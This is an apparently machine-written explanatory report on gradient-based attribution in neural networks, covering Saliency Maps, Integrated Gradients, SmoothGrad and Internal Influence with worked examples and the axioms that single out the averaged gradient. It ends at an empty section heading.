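# Internal Influence and the axioms behind gradient-based attribution: Saliency Maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

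## Background: explaining a network's output with gradients

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by differentiating a number the network computes, usually its score for one class of object, with respect to the network's inputs or units inside it. If the derivative for an input is large, a small change to that input changes the score a lot. Since about 2010, researchers have used these derivatives to study which pixels of a photograph, or which words of a text, a prediction depended on. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) later defined Internal Influence as the derivative of a chosen output with respect to a unit at a chosen layer, averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs.

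Two words that sound alike have different meanings here. Influence is how fast a chosen output changes as one input or hidden unit changes, averaged over a set of inputs. Attribution is the share of an output, or of its change from some reference point, that a method credits to one input or hidden unit. If a score is simply 3x and x happens to be 2, the influence of x is 3, while its attribution, counted from a reference value of 0, is 6. (Confusingly, "attribution method" is also the general name for methods of either kind.)

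### A classifier as a function

A trained classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) uses an image network called Inception, whose input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network takes 150,528 numbers and returns scores for 1,000 kinds of object. These kinds come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its most widely used subset has 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Training adjusts the network's internal weights. They don't change afterwards, so explaining a prediction means explaining the output of one fixed, very complicated function.

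The function has a layered form. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write it as

$$f(x) = W^m\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m$$

where each $W$ is a table of weights, each $b$ a list of constants and $\phi$ a simple non-linear function. Every layer takes weighted sums of the numbers below it, adds the constants and (except at the very end) applies $\phi$. The numbers that appear between input and output are the values of the hidden units. Without $\phi$ the whole stack would collapse into a single linear function, so all the interesting behaviour depends on it. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(x, 0): positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero.

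The last layer produces one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A further step, the softmax function, turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

It matters whether we explain a logit or a probability, because a change in the image can raise the probability of "camera" just by lowering the logits of the other classes. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate images typical of a class. They found that the same procedure gave poor images with probabilities. Leino and colleagues, however, used softmax outputs, which are probabilities, in some of their experiments.

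### Gradients and backpropagation

The partial derivative of a score with respect to one input is the rate at which the score changes when that input moves slightly and all others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives. In a linear model, the derivative with respect to an input is that input's coefficient, and people have long inspected coefficients to see what a linear model relies on. Simonyan and colleagues extended this practice to deep networks using a Taylor expansion. Near a given image $I_0$, the score is approximately a linear function $w^TI + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. The gradient's entries can therefore be read as coefficients, but only near $I_0$.

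One could estimate the gradient by nudging each input in turn and running the network again, some 150,000 times for a single picture. Backpropagation gets every partial derivative in one backward pass. It rests on the chain rule of calculus, by which the slopes along a chain of computations multiply. A toy network with two inputs and two ReLU units, $a$ and $b$, is enough to see it work:

$$a=\max(2x_1-x_2+1,\,0),\qquad b=\max(x_1-x_2,\,0),\qquad S=3a+5b$$

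At $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$ the forward computation gives $a=1$, $b=0$ and $S=3$. The backward pass starts at the score, whose slope is 3 with respect to $a$ and 5 with respect to $b$. A ReLU passes the slope on unchanged if the sum inside it is positive and replaces it with zero if the sum is negative. The sum inside $a$ is 1, so its slope stays 3, and the sum inside $b$ is −1, so its slope becomes zero. Multiplying the slope of 3 by the weights into $a$ gives 3 × 2 = 6 for $x_1$ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the score from 3 to 3.06, which matches the slope of 6.

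The backward pass also computes the slopes for the hidden units on its way to the inputs, so they require no extra computation. Internal Influence averages these slopes. Unit $b$ has a slope of 5 even though it is switched off and no tiny change to the inputs would switch it on, which suggests that sensitivity to a hidden unit is different from sensitivity to an input.

### Heatmaps

The pixel scores can be drawn as a heatmap, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the derivative for each of a pixel's three colour channels and used the largest as the pixel's score. They interpreted the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object. That expectation is an extra assumption, because the derivative only describes the effect of small changes near one image.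 A viewer who sees a bright patch usually draws the stronger conclusion that the network used that patch to recognise the object.

This report refers to three methods of computing the scores. A Saliency Map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the input, evaluated at the actual input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of information. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

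### Saturation

One reason to average gradients is that a feature can matter a lot even when the slope at the input is zero. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input value of 2, the slope is zero because small changes to the input don't affect the score. Yet setting the input to 0 would reduce the score to 0. This is called saturation. The derivative is correct, but it doesn't reliably measure the feature's importance.

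*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the gradient misses the feature that decides the class. Three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. Only horizontal position decides the class, but the class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its gradient there is zero. Second derivatives can identify the horizontal direction as the one that matters, but they can't distinguish left from right. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, second derivatives are zero too.

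Sundararajan and colleagues tested how often this happens in a large network, Inception, by gradually brightening thirty random ImageNet pictures from black to normal intensity and recording the score for the top class. The score levelled off for every picture, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened too, so the cause is not just that softmax caps probabilities at one. The researchers hypothesized that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well. Their measurements clearly show the flattening itself, at least for this network and this way of dimming a picture.

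### Judging maps by eye

When different methods give different heatmaps of the same prediction, we can't choose between them just by looking, because a strange map has two possible explanations. For example, Inception classified one of the test photographs as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but the brightest pixels of the gradient map lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Either those areas mattered to the network in some way that no person would guess, or the gradient was a bad guide to what mattered, and the map would look the same in both cases.

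Sundararajan and colleagues tested this by blacking out the areas in question and running the network again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the gradients of the altered picture still fell mostly outside the camera, so the method was at fault for this photograph. The same researchers warn that removing pixels produces unnatural images, and that a score may drop only because the network was not trained on anything like them. That concern is weaker here because the score did not drop, but it is serious in other cases, and tests that remove inputs have other complications too.

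In other cases, a heatmap looks wrong because the network relies on unexpected features. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. Cars and highways appear together so often in training photographs that the road predicts the label, and nothing in ordinary training discourages this shortcut. A correct heatmap of such a classifier would highlight the road instead of the car, and most viewers would call it a bad map.

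Researchers call an explanation plausible if it fits what a person expects, and faithful if it fits what the network does. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia detector, whose heatmap counts as plausible if it covers the parts of the lung where a radiologist would look. Checking this is useful for finding out whether doctor and detector agree, but it is a poor test of the explanation method. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such a test gives a low score to a faithful map of a model that behaves oddly, and can give a high score to a map that has nothing to do with the model. Such a map is easy to produce. An edge detector, for example, traces outlines with no access to the network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its output strikingly resembled the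 heatmaps of several published methods.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that one cannot tell in advance whether the speckle in gradient maps reflects how networks really classify or something more superficial. Smilkov and colleagues had no known right answer to compare against, so they judged their method by eye on 200 pictures, partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. The faithful map of the highway classifier fails by that standard. The paper also shows that a map's appearance depends heavily on how it is drawn. A few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless one caps the values (the paper suggests the 99th percentile).

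Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 participants to judge whether an AI system had answered questions about a text correctly. Some saw words highlighted by Integrated Gradients and others saw words highlighted by people, but all believed that the highlights came from the AI. Participants rated the human highlights about 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale, although the people who made them had no view into the model. Participants judged 92 of 128 answers correctly with the human highlights and 97 of 120 with Integrated Gradients. The differences in accuracy across the highlighting conditions and a control without any explanation were not statistically significant. The study provides little evidence about which highlights are best, because the groups were small, the material was text, and half of the AI's answers were wrong by design.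 The researchers suspect that the ratings reflect explanation confirmation bias, their term for the habit of grading an explanation by how well it matches one's own sense of what is relevant. Consistent with this, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on images, reports that people tend to conclude that the AI is right when the map highlights informative areas.

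### Axioms

Attribution scores must be chosen by a rule rather than judged by eye, because the network's output alone does not determine them. Wang and colleagues observe that there is one prediction to explain but an unknown score for every input, so infinitely many ways of dividing up the prediction are arithmetically possible. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) add that every experimental test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by disturbing the data, by the network and by the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

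An axiom is a condition that any acceptable method has to meet for every network and every input to which the condition applies. For example, linear agreement requires an input's influence in a linear model to equal its coefficient. We can check mathematically whether a method meets an axiom, without looking at heatmaps. A uniqueness theorem shows that exactly one method meets all the axioms on a given list, so anyone who rejects that method has to reject at least one of the axioms. This style of argument comes from economics and cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley, Robert Aumann and others used it to divide a joint cost or gain among the participants.

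The disagreement is then about axioms, so people can state it precisely, but it remains. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to add up to the change in the score from the baseline, but Leino and colleagues see no reason to require this of influence, and their theorem singles out a different formula. Wang and colleagues also caution that a method may satisfy every commonly used axiom and still produce nothing meaningful.

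### The order of events

In a paper released as a preprint in December 2009 and published in 2010, Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability to explain individual predictions for flowers, handwritten digits and molecules that may cause mutations. In an appendix, they proposed a method similar to SmoothGrad, averaging the gradients in a small box around each point to reduce the effect of outliers in the training data.

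In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to a deep image network and named the result a Saliency Map. They also used the maps to locate objects in an ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had not been trained on object positions. Integrated Gradients grew out of the 2016 study of saturation and took its axiomatic form in 2017. It is still a standard point of comparison, and *ConEx* (2026) compares a newer method for images with eight other methods, including Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad also appeared in 2017 and, like Integrated Gradients, came from researchers at Google. In 2018 Leino and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published Internal Influence, which lets the user choose the layer, the output and the distribution of inputs.

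## What Internal Influence measures: a layer, a question and a set of inputs

Computing a slope requires choosing which units to vary, which output to watch and at which inputs to measure. Leino and colleagues make these choices explicit as the three parameters of Internal Influence: the slice, the quantity of interest and the distribution of interest, respectively. Different choices can give different influences for the same unit of the same network, and these results can all be correct.

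### The definition

The quantity of interest is a function f that takes an input x and returns one real number. A classifier may return a thousand scores, so the user first has to reduce them to one number, for instance by picking the score for "cat". Leino and colleagues require f to be continuous and differentiable.

A slice splits f into two parts. The first, h, turns the input into a list of hidden values z = h(x), and the second, g, turns these into the quantity of interest, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The cut usually follows a layer, and z_j is then the activation, or value, of unit j in that layer. Other cuts are allowed, but everything g needs must pass through z. This condition matters in networks with skip connections, which copy values past part of a layer. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a language model of this kind,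 in which components called attention heads move information between words while skip connections carry each word's values forward. A cut through the attention heads alone would not be a slice, because the output also depends on the copied values.

The distribution of interest P is a probability distribution over inputs. Given all three, the influence of hidden unit j is

$$\chi_j^s(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

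where s stands for the slice and 𝔼 for the average over inputs x drawn from P. To compute it, draw an input x from P, run the network as far as the cut, and find how fast g changes when z_j moves and the other hidden values stay where they are. Then average over many draws. If P is a set of N photographs with equal weight, the influence is just the mean of N slopes, and each slope comes from an ordinary backward pass. (A ReLU has no derivative exactly at zero. Simonyan and colleagues set the slope to zero there, and that convention makes the formula usable for ReLU networks.)

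Input influence is the special case in which h is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Then z = x and g = f, and the formula becomes the average of ∂f/∂x_i over P.

Leino and colleagues also prove a lemma that links the two cases. Drawing x from P and computing h(x) produces a distribution over hidden values, and averaging ∂g/∂z_j over that distribution gives the same number as before. So we can ignore the pixels and treat the hidden layer as the input layer of a smaller network g, provided we keep track of which hidden values occur and how often. The next section uses the axioms to address why one should average derivatives at all.

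### What the quantity of interest asks

We can use the score for one class to ask what makes the network favour that class. Leino and colleagues also use the difference between two class scores, which they call a comparative quantity, to ask why the network chose one class rather than another. Differentiation is linear, so a unit's influence on the comparative quantity is its influence on the first score minus its influence on the second.

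This can change the ranking of units. Suppose a unit that detects wheels has an influence of 4 on both "sports car" and "convertible", while a unit that detects hard roofs has an influence of 2 on "sports car" and −1 on "convertible". The wheel unit ranks first for the question "why a sports car?". For "why a sports car rather than a convertible?", the roof unit ranks first, with an influence of 3 compared with 0 for the wheel unit. Leino and colleagues used the second question to study VGG16, an image network, and in most of their pictures the most influential group of units responded to the car's top.

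The choice between logits and probabilities matters here too. The difference of two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, S_i − S_j = ln(P_i/P_j), so the other 998 classes have no effect on it. A difference of probabilities, however, can change when only a third class's score changes. If two classes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a third gains enough to halve both, their difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1 although the odds between them are still two to one. Leino and colleagues define the comparative quantity on softmax outputs, while Lu and colleagues use logits. For a sentence with a missing verb, Lu and colleagues subtract the logit of "are" from that of "is", so the sign of a word's influence shows which verb form it pushes the model towards. In the sentences they plotted, the subject pushed the model towards the correct form, and another noun between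 the subject and the verb pushed it towards the wrong one.

The quantity of interest can come from a hidden layer as well as the output layer. To find out what an influential hidden unit responds to, Leino and colleagues use the unit's activation as the quantity and measure the influence of the pixels on it.

### What the distribution of interest asks

If P puts all its weight on one photograph, the average has a single term, so the influence is the gradient at that photograph. This choice is for explaining why the network treated that photograph as it did. If P covers all the cat pictures in a dataset, the influence shows which units generally drive the "cat" score on those pictures. Leino and colleagues describe this as the "essence" of the class to the network. If P covers the whole dataset, the influence shows which units matter across the population.

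For pixels, the class-wide question rarely has a useful answer. A cat's ear may be at the top left of one photograph and in the middle of the next, so the average slope for a fixed pixel combines photographs where it shows an ear with others where it shows a sofa or grass. Leino and colleagues give this variability as their reason for measuring inside the network, where a single unit may respond to ears wherever they are. The choices of slice and distribution therefore depend on each other, because a broader set of inputs increases the need for a layer whose units keep the same meaning from one input to the next.

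Other definitions tie the distribution to one input x. Lu and colleagues average over D(x), a distribution that describes the neighbourhood of x. Leino and colleagues let P be any distribution, including one whose members share only a label.

### An example with two hidden units

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad g=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2-2)-z_2$$

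The slice cuts the network after z₁ and z₂, and the quantity of interest is the output of g. The inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), and for both, the hidden values happen to equal the input values.

At (2, 1) the sum inside the outer ReLU is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the ReLU passes changes on. A small increase in z₁ raises g by three times as much. A small increase in z₂ raises g by twice as much, because it adds three times the increase through the ReLU and subtracts the increase once through the last term. The hidden influences are therefore (3, 2). At (1, 0.5) the sum is −0.5, so the ReLU returns zero, and small changes leave it at zero. Only the term −z₂ still affects g, so the influences are (0, −1).

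The chain rule gives the input influences. The input x₁ feeds both hidden units with a slope of 1, so its influence is the sum of their influences, which is 5 at the first point and −1 at the second. The input x₂ feeds only z₂, with a slope of −1, so its influence is −2 at the first point and 1 at the second.

| Inputs averaged over | Influence of z₁ and z₂ | Influence of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
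| (2, 1) alone | 3 and 2 | 5 and −2 |
| (1, 0.5) alone | 0 and −1 | −1 and 1 |
| both, with equal weight | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 and −0.5 |

The influence of z₂ is 2 at the first point and −1 at the second. Through the last term, z₂ always lowers the output, but once z₁ + z₂ exceeds 2, it also raises the output by a larger amount. The average of 0.5 matches neither point and depends on how they are weighted. If the first point has weight p and the second 1 − p, the average influence is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is zero when p is a third and negative when p is smaller. An influence near zero can therefore mean that a unit does nothing, or that it has opposite effects on different inputs. When averaging over a large class, it helps to look at the spread of the slopes as well as their mean.

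In this example, we can also compute the averaged input influences from the averaged hidden ones (1.5 + 0.5 = 2), but only because both hidden units are switched on at both points. This no longer works if we add a third input, (1, 2), where z₂ is switched off. The hidden influences there are again (0, −1), but both input influences are zero because small changes to the inputs don't change z₂, and small changes to z₁ don't change g. Averaged equally over the three points, the influence of x₁ is (5 − 1 + 0)/3 = 4/3, whereas multiplying the average slopes gives the wrong value, 1. Lu and colleagues prove a chain rule for influence along a route through the network, and their formula also multiplies separately at each input before averaging.

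Software implementations of Internal Influence may return different numbers for the same network. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, uses the name only for one distribution, the straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the outer ReLU is off for the first two thirds of the line to (2, 1), so the hidden influences are (1, 0) instead of (3, 2). The InternalInfluence class in TruLens' *Attribution Methods* follows the general definition but by default multiplies the result by the activation, which turns (3, 2) at the point (2, 1) into (6, 2).

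Multiplying a unit's influence by its activation brings the result closer to an attribution and removes a dependence on the unit's scale. Suppose a programmer makes z₂ ten times larger and divides its outgoing weights by ten. The network computes the same function, but the influence of z₂ at (2, 1) drops from 2 to 0.2. Its activation rises from 1 to 10, so the product is still 2. A ranking of hidden units by influence alone therefore depends partly on each unit's scale.

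### When the rest of the network is linear

In many classifiers the last hidden layer leads to the logits through nothing but a weighted sum. If the slice cuts there, then

$$g(z)=\sum_j w_jz_j+b,\qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}=w_j$$

for every z. The slope is the same everywhere, so the average over any distribution is also w_j. The influence of a unit on the logit is its readout weight, whether P contains one photograph or a million.

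*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) provides a published case. Its method uses gradients at a late layer to locate objects in images. The units in that layer form feature maps, grids of units that detect the same pattern at different positions. Grad-CAM weights each map by the gradient of the class logit, averaged over the map's positions. The paper shows that these weights equal the readout weights, up to a constant factor, in networks that average each map and then take a weighted sum of the averages. With Z positions per map, the factor is 1/Z, which doesn't affect which regions stand out. An older method, CAM, used the readout weights directly and only worked for networks of this design.

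At the last hidden layer, the influence on a logit can't explain why two photographs received different scores, because the difference lies entirely in their activations. An attribution such as w_j z_j varies between photographs, so it is more informative for this question.

Probabilities behave differently even when the logits are linear. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial z_j}=P_c\Big(w_{cj}-\sum_k P_k\,w_{kj}\Big)$$

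where w_cj is the weight from unit j to class c. With two classes this simplifies to P₁P₂(w₁j − w₂j). The factor P₁P₂ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure. An average over a class of images therefore gives an undecided case about 25 times the weight of a confident one, although P gives them equal weight. A user who wants to know what drives the clearest cats would do better to choose the logit.

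### Influence and activation

An activation measures how strongly a unit responds to an input, while an influence measures how strongly the output responds to the unit. In the worked example at (1, 0.5), z₁ has the larger activation, 1 against 0.5, but its influence is zero because the outer ReLU blocks it. Leino and colleagues warn that a unit may be highly active without contributing to the prediction, and support this with experiments on VGG16.

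More recent evidence comes from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, in which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied Google's Gemma-2 family of language models. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's hidden values as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. From each feature's weights, they read off the words it appears to stand for. An input score measures how active the feature is on those words, and an output score measures how much the model's probability for them rises when the researchers amplify the feature. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, features rarely scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in roughly the last third. One early feature responded to the word "primary" with an input score of 0.82 but had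 an output score of 0.000005.

Arad and colleagues computed the output score by amplifying the features heavily instead of taking a derivative, so it doesn't strictly measure influence. A low score also doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. At high strength, the "primary" feature made the model mostly repeat "school", with only an occasional "primary", as if the model were continuing from the word "primary". The study still shows that what activates a feature is an unreliable guide to what the feature does.

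### Influence functions measure something else

In machine learning, "influence" also refers to the effect of training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the network without each example would take far too long, so they estimate the effect with a derivative. For a training example u and a test input t, the loss on t (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) changes at the rate

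$$-\nabla_\theta L(t,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(u,\hat\theta)$$

as u receives slightly more weight in training. Here θ̂ is the list of trained weights, L is the loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effect in turn, retrained, and found that predicted and actual changes matched closely.

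Influence functions and Internal Influence are both derivatives, but influence functions let the network's weights change, while Internal Influence keeps them fixed and varies a hidden value. For the car classifier that relies on the highway, Internal Influence could identify a unit that responds to roads, and influence functions could identify the training photographs that led the network to rely on roads.

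The two fields also share other vocabulary. Captum keeps its Internal Influence class among its attribution methods, but its separate "influence" module, described in Captum's *Influential Examples*, is for finding influential training examples. The 2018 paper's term "distributional influence" is similar to the title of *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, which studies how training data affect the distribution of a model's outputs. The outputs vary because training twice on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, can produce two different networks. Internal Influence uses a single network and a distribution over its inputs.

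## The axioms that single out the averaged gradient

One could summarise a network's slopes over a set of inputs in many ways, such as taking their mean, median or largest value, or averaging their sizes and ignoring their signs. Leino and colleagues take the mean because no other rule meets three conditions that they consider natural. They prove this for inputs, then add two conditions to cover hidden units.

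### Three conditions on an influence measure

An influence measure is a rule that takes a quantity of interest f, a distribution P and an input i, and returns a number χ_i(f, P). Linear agreement fixes this number for linear functions:

$$f(x)=\sum_k \alpha_k x_k\quad\Rightarrow\quad \chi_i(f,P)=\alpha_i \ \text{ for every } P$$

If a model values a house at 3 times its floor area plus 20 times its number of bathrooms, the influence of floor area should be 3, whichever houses P contains, because adding one unit of area always adds 3 to the value.

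Distributional marginality is about pairs of functions. If f₁ and f₂ have the same slope for input i at every point that P can produce, that input must have the same influence in both:

$$P\!\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}(X)=\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}(X)\right)=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad \chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i(f_2,P)$$

Here X is an input drawn from P. The two functions may have different outputs and different slopes with respect to the other input variables, and they may differ in any way outside P. Leino and colleagues want the measure to ignore points outside P because a deep network behaves unpredictably on inputs far from its data.

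Distribution linearity covers mixtures. If P draws from a distribution P_a with weight w(a), then

$$P=\int w(a)\,P_a\,da\quad\Rightarrow\quad \chi_i(f,P)=\int w(a)\,\chi_i(f,P_a)\,da$$

If 30% of the photographs in a collection show night scenes and the rest show day scenes, the influence over the collection must be 0.3 times the influence over the night scenes plus 0.7 times the influence over the day scenes, so rarer kinds of input count for less.

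### The proof for inputs

The argument starts with a point mass, a distribution that always produces the same input a. Let s be the slope of f at a with respect to x_i, and let ℓ(x) = s·x_i. Linear agreement implies that the influence of x_i on ℓ is s. The functions f and ℓ may differ elsewhere, but they have the same slope with respect to x_i at a, the only input the distribution produces. Distributional marginality therefore implies that the influence of x_i on f is also s.

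Any distribution is a mixture of point masses in which a has weight P(a). Distribution linearity then gives

$$\chi_i(f,P)=\int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\,P(a)\,da$$

which is the average slope over P. For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and let P contain (2, 5) and (4, 1) with equal weight. At (2, 5) the slope for x₁ is 5, so we compare f with 5x₁. At (4, 1) the slope is 1, so we compare f with x₁. The influence of x₁ has to be (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

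Other fields also use this formula. Statisticians call the average partial derivative of a prediction the average marginal effect, and *Generalized Kernel Regularized Least Squares* (2022) describes software that computes it. In sensitivity analysis, which studies how a simulation's output depends on its settings, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) averages over the whole input space because the derivative at a single point depends on which point is chosen. The theorem adds a reason to prefer the plain average. Each of the measures below breaks exactly one of the three axioms.

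| Measure of input i | Formula | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 𝔼 \|∂f/∂x_i\| | Linear agreement |
| Mean squared derivative | 𝔼 (∂f/∂x_i)² | Linear agreement |
| Gradient times input | 𝔼 [x_i · ∂f/∂x_i] | Linear agreement |
| Average effect of a unit step | 𝔼 [f(x with x_i + 1) − f(x)] | Distributional marginality |
| Median derivative | median of ∂f/∂x_i | Distribution linearity |

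### Without linear agreement

Distributional marginality and distribution linearity allow a whole family of measures. At a point mass, the influence can depend only on the point a and the slope there, so it equals φ_i(a, s) for some function φ_i. Distribution linearity extends this to every P:

$$\chi_i(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\varphi_i\!\left(x,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right)\right]$$

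Every average of this form also meets both axioms, provided the average exists. Choosing φ_i(x, s) = |s| gives the mean absolute derivative, s² gives the mean squared derivative, and x_i·s gives gradient times input. φ_i can also be a constant, so a rule that gives every input of every network an influence of 7 would meet both axioms. Adding linear agreement leaves only φ_i(x, s) = s, because a linear function can have any slope s at any point.

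People who screen inputs for importance have a good reason to reject linear agreement, because derivatives of opposite sign can cancel when averaged. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the two slopes of z₂, 2 and −1, average to zero if the first has a weight of one third. The mean absolute derivative is 4/3 and the mean squared derivative is 2, so neither would make z₂ look irrelevant. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) gives this cancellation as the reason for using absolute or squared derivatives. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes the same correction to an older method by Morris, which changes one setting of a simulation at a time and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. Morris averaged these ratios with their signs, and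 in 2007 Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging their absolute values.

One could answer the objection about signs by weakening the axiom to require only the size of a coefficient. The mean absolute derivative satisfies this version. The mean squared derivative still fails, because it returns 9 for a coefficient of 3. Taking the square root of the mean would fix this but violate distribution linearity.

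Ignoring signs is also natural for a classifier that returns only a yes or a no. The scale of such a classifier's weights has no meaning, because doubling the weights and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) therefore proves a result about rankings. For linear classifiers, its measure gives one feature at least as much influence as another exactly when the first feature's weight is at least as large in absolute value.

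A different objection is that an input can have a non-zero coefficient even if it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose a thermometer reads the true temperature plus some electronic drift, and a second sensor reads only the drift. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the temperature exactly. The drift sensor has a coefficient of −1, although its reading has nothing to do with the temperature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies such inputs, called suppressors, which improve a prediction although they are statistically independent of the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects that many popular attribution methods give suppressors non-zero importance, which may lead a user to try to change the target by manipulating a variable that has no effect on it.

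This is a strong objection if the user wants to know which measurements carry information about the temperature. Each sensor's covariance with the model's output would answer that question better than the coefficients, because it is zero for the drift sensor and positive for the thermometer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends a correction for linear models to non-linear ones. The method starts from a linear approximation near one input, which can come from the gradient, and transforms its weights to reduce the credit given to suppressors such as the drift sensor. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, it produced fewer false positives, meaning cases where suppressors received credit. But the model does subtract the drift reading, so its prediction will be wrong if that sensor fails. For a user who wants to know what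 the model computes, −1 is the right answer for the drift sensor, and linear agreement is the right axiom.

Gradient times input breaks linear agreement for another reason. It measures attribution, so for 3x at x = 2 it returns 6 instead of the coefficient 3. TruLens' *Distributions of Interest* describes multiplying by the input as a conversion from "influence space" to "attribution space". A user who wants contributions should reject linear agreement, but then needs other axioms to choose among the many remaining measures.

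### Without distributional marginality

The average effect of a unit step is the change in f when x_i increases by one, averaged over the inputs. In a linear model this change always equals the coefficient of x_i, so the measure satisfies linear agreement. It also satisfies distribution linearity because it is an average over inputs. But it violates distributional marginality. At x = 1.5, the functions ReLU(x − 2) and 0 both have a slope of zero, but a unit step raises the first by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

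*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) argues for steps of this kind. In a linear model, the derivative equals the effect of a one-unit increase, but in a non-linear model the two can differ greatly. For f(x) = x² at x = 0.5, the derivative is 1, while increasing x to 1.5 raises the function by 2. Someone deciding whether to raise a dose by one unit needs to know the change over the full unit.

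Measuring the change over a finite step requires choosing the step's size. The saturated score in the background section stops rising once its input reaches 1, so a one-unit step up or down from 2 leaves it unchanged and, like the derivative, fails to show that the input matters. Only a step down of more than one unit shows this. *fmeffects* (2023), which presents software for these calculations, notes that users often want a step size that is intuitive for the quantity in question. The software also checks how well a straight line between the start and end of the step describes the function, by comparing the line's squared error with that of a constant equal to the mean prediction. For x² between 0.5 and 1.5, the line's error is about a tenth of the constant's. When the line's error is larger than the constant's, describing the change as a steady rate would be misleading.

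A step can also produce an input unlike any in the data. If a pixel already has its maximum brightness, a step up gives it a value that no photograph contains, and the network's response may be arbitrary. Distributional marginality excludes such comparisons, although even an infinitely small step in a single pixel can point away from the set of photographs. Rejecting the axiom means trusting the network's response to every input the steps produce. That is reasonable for a dose within the range of the data, but much less so for pixels.

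### Young's marginality principle

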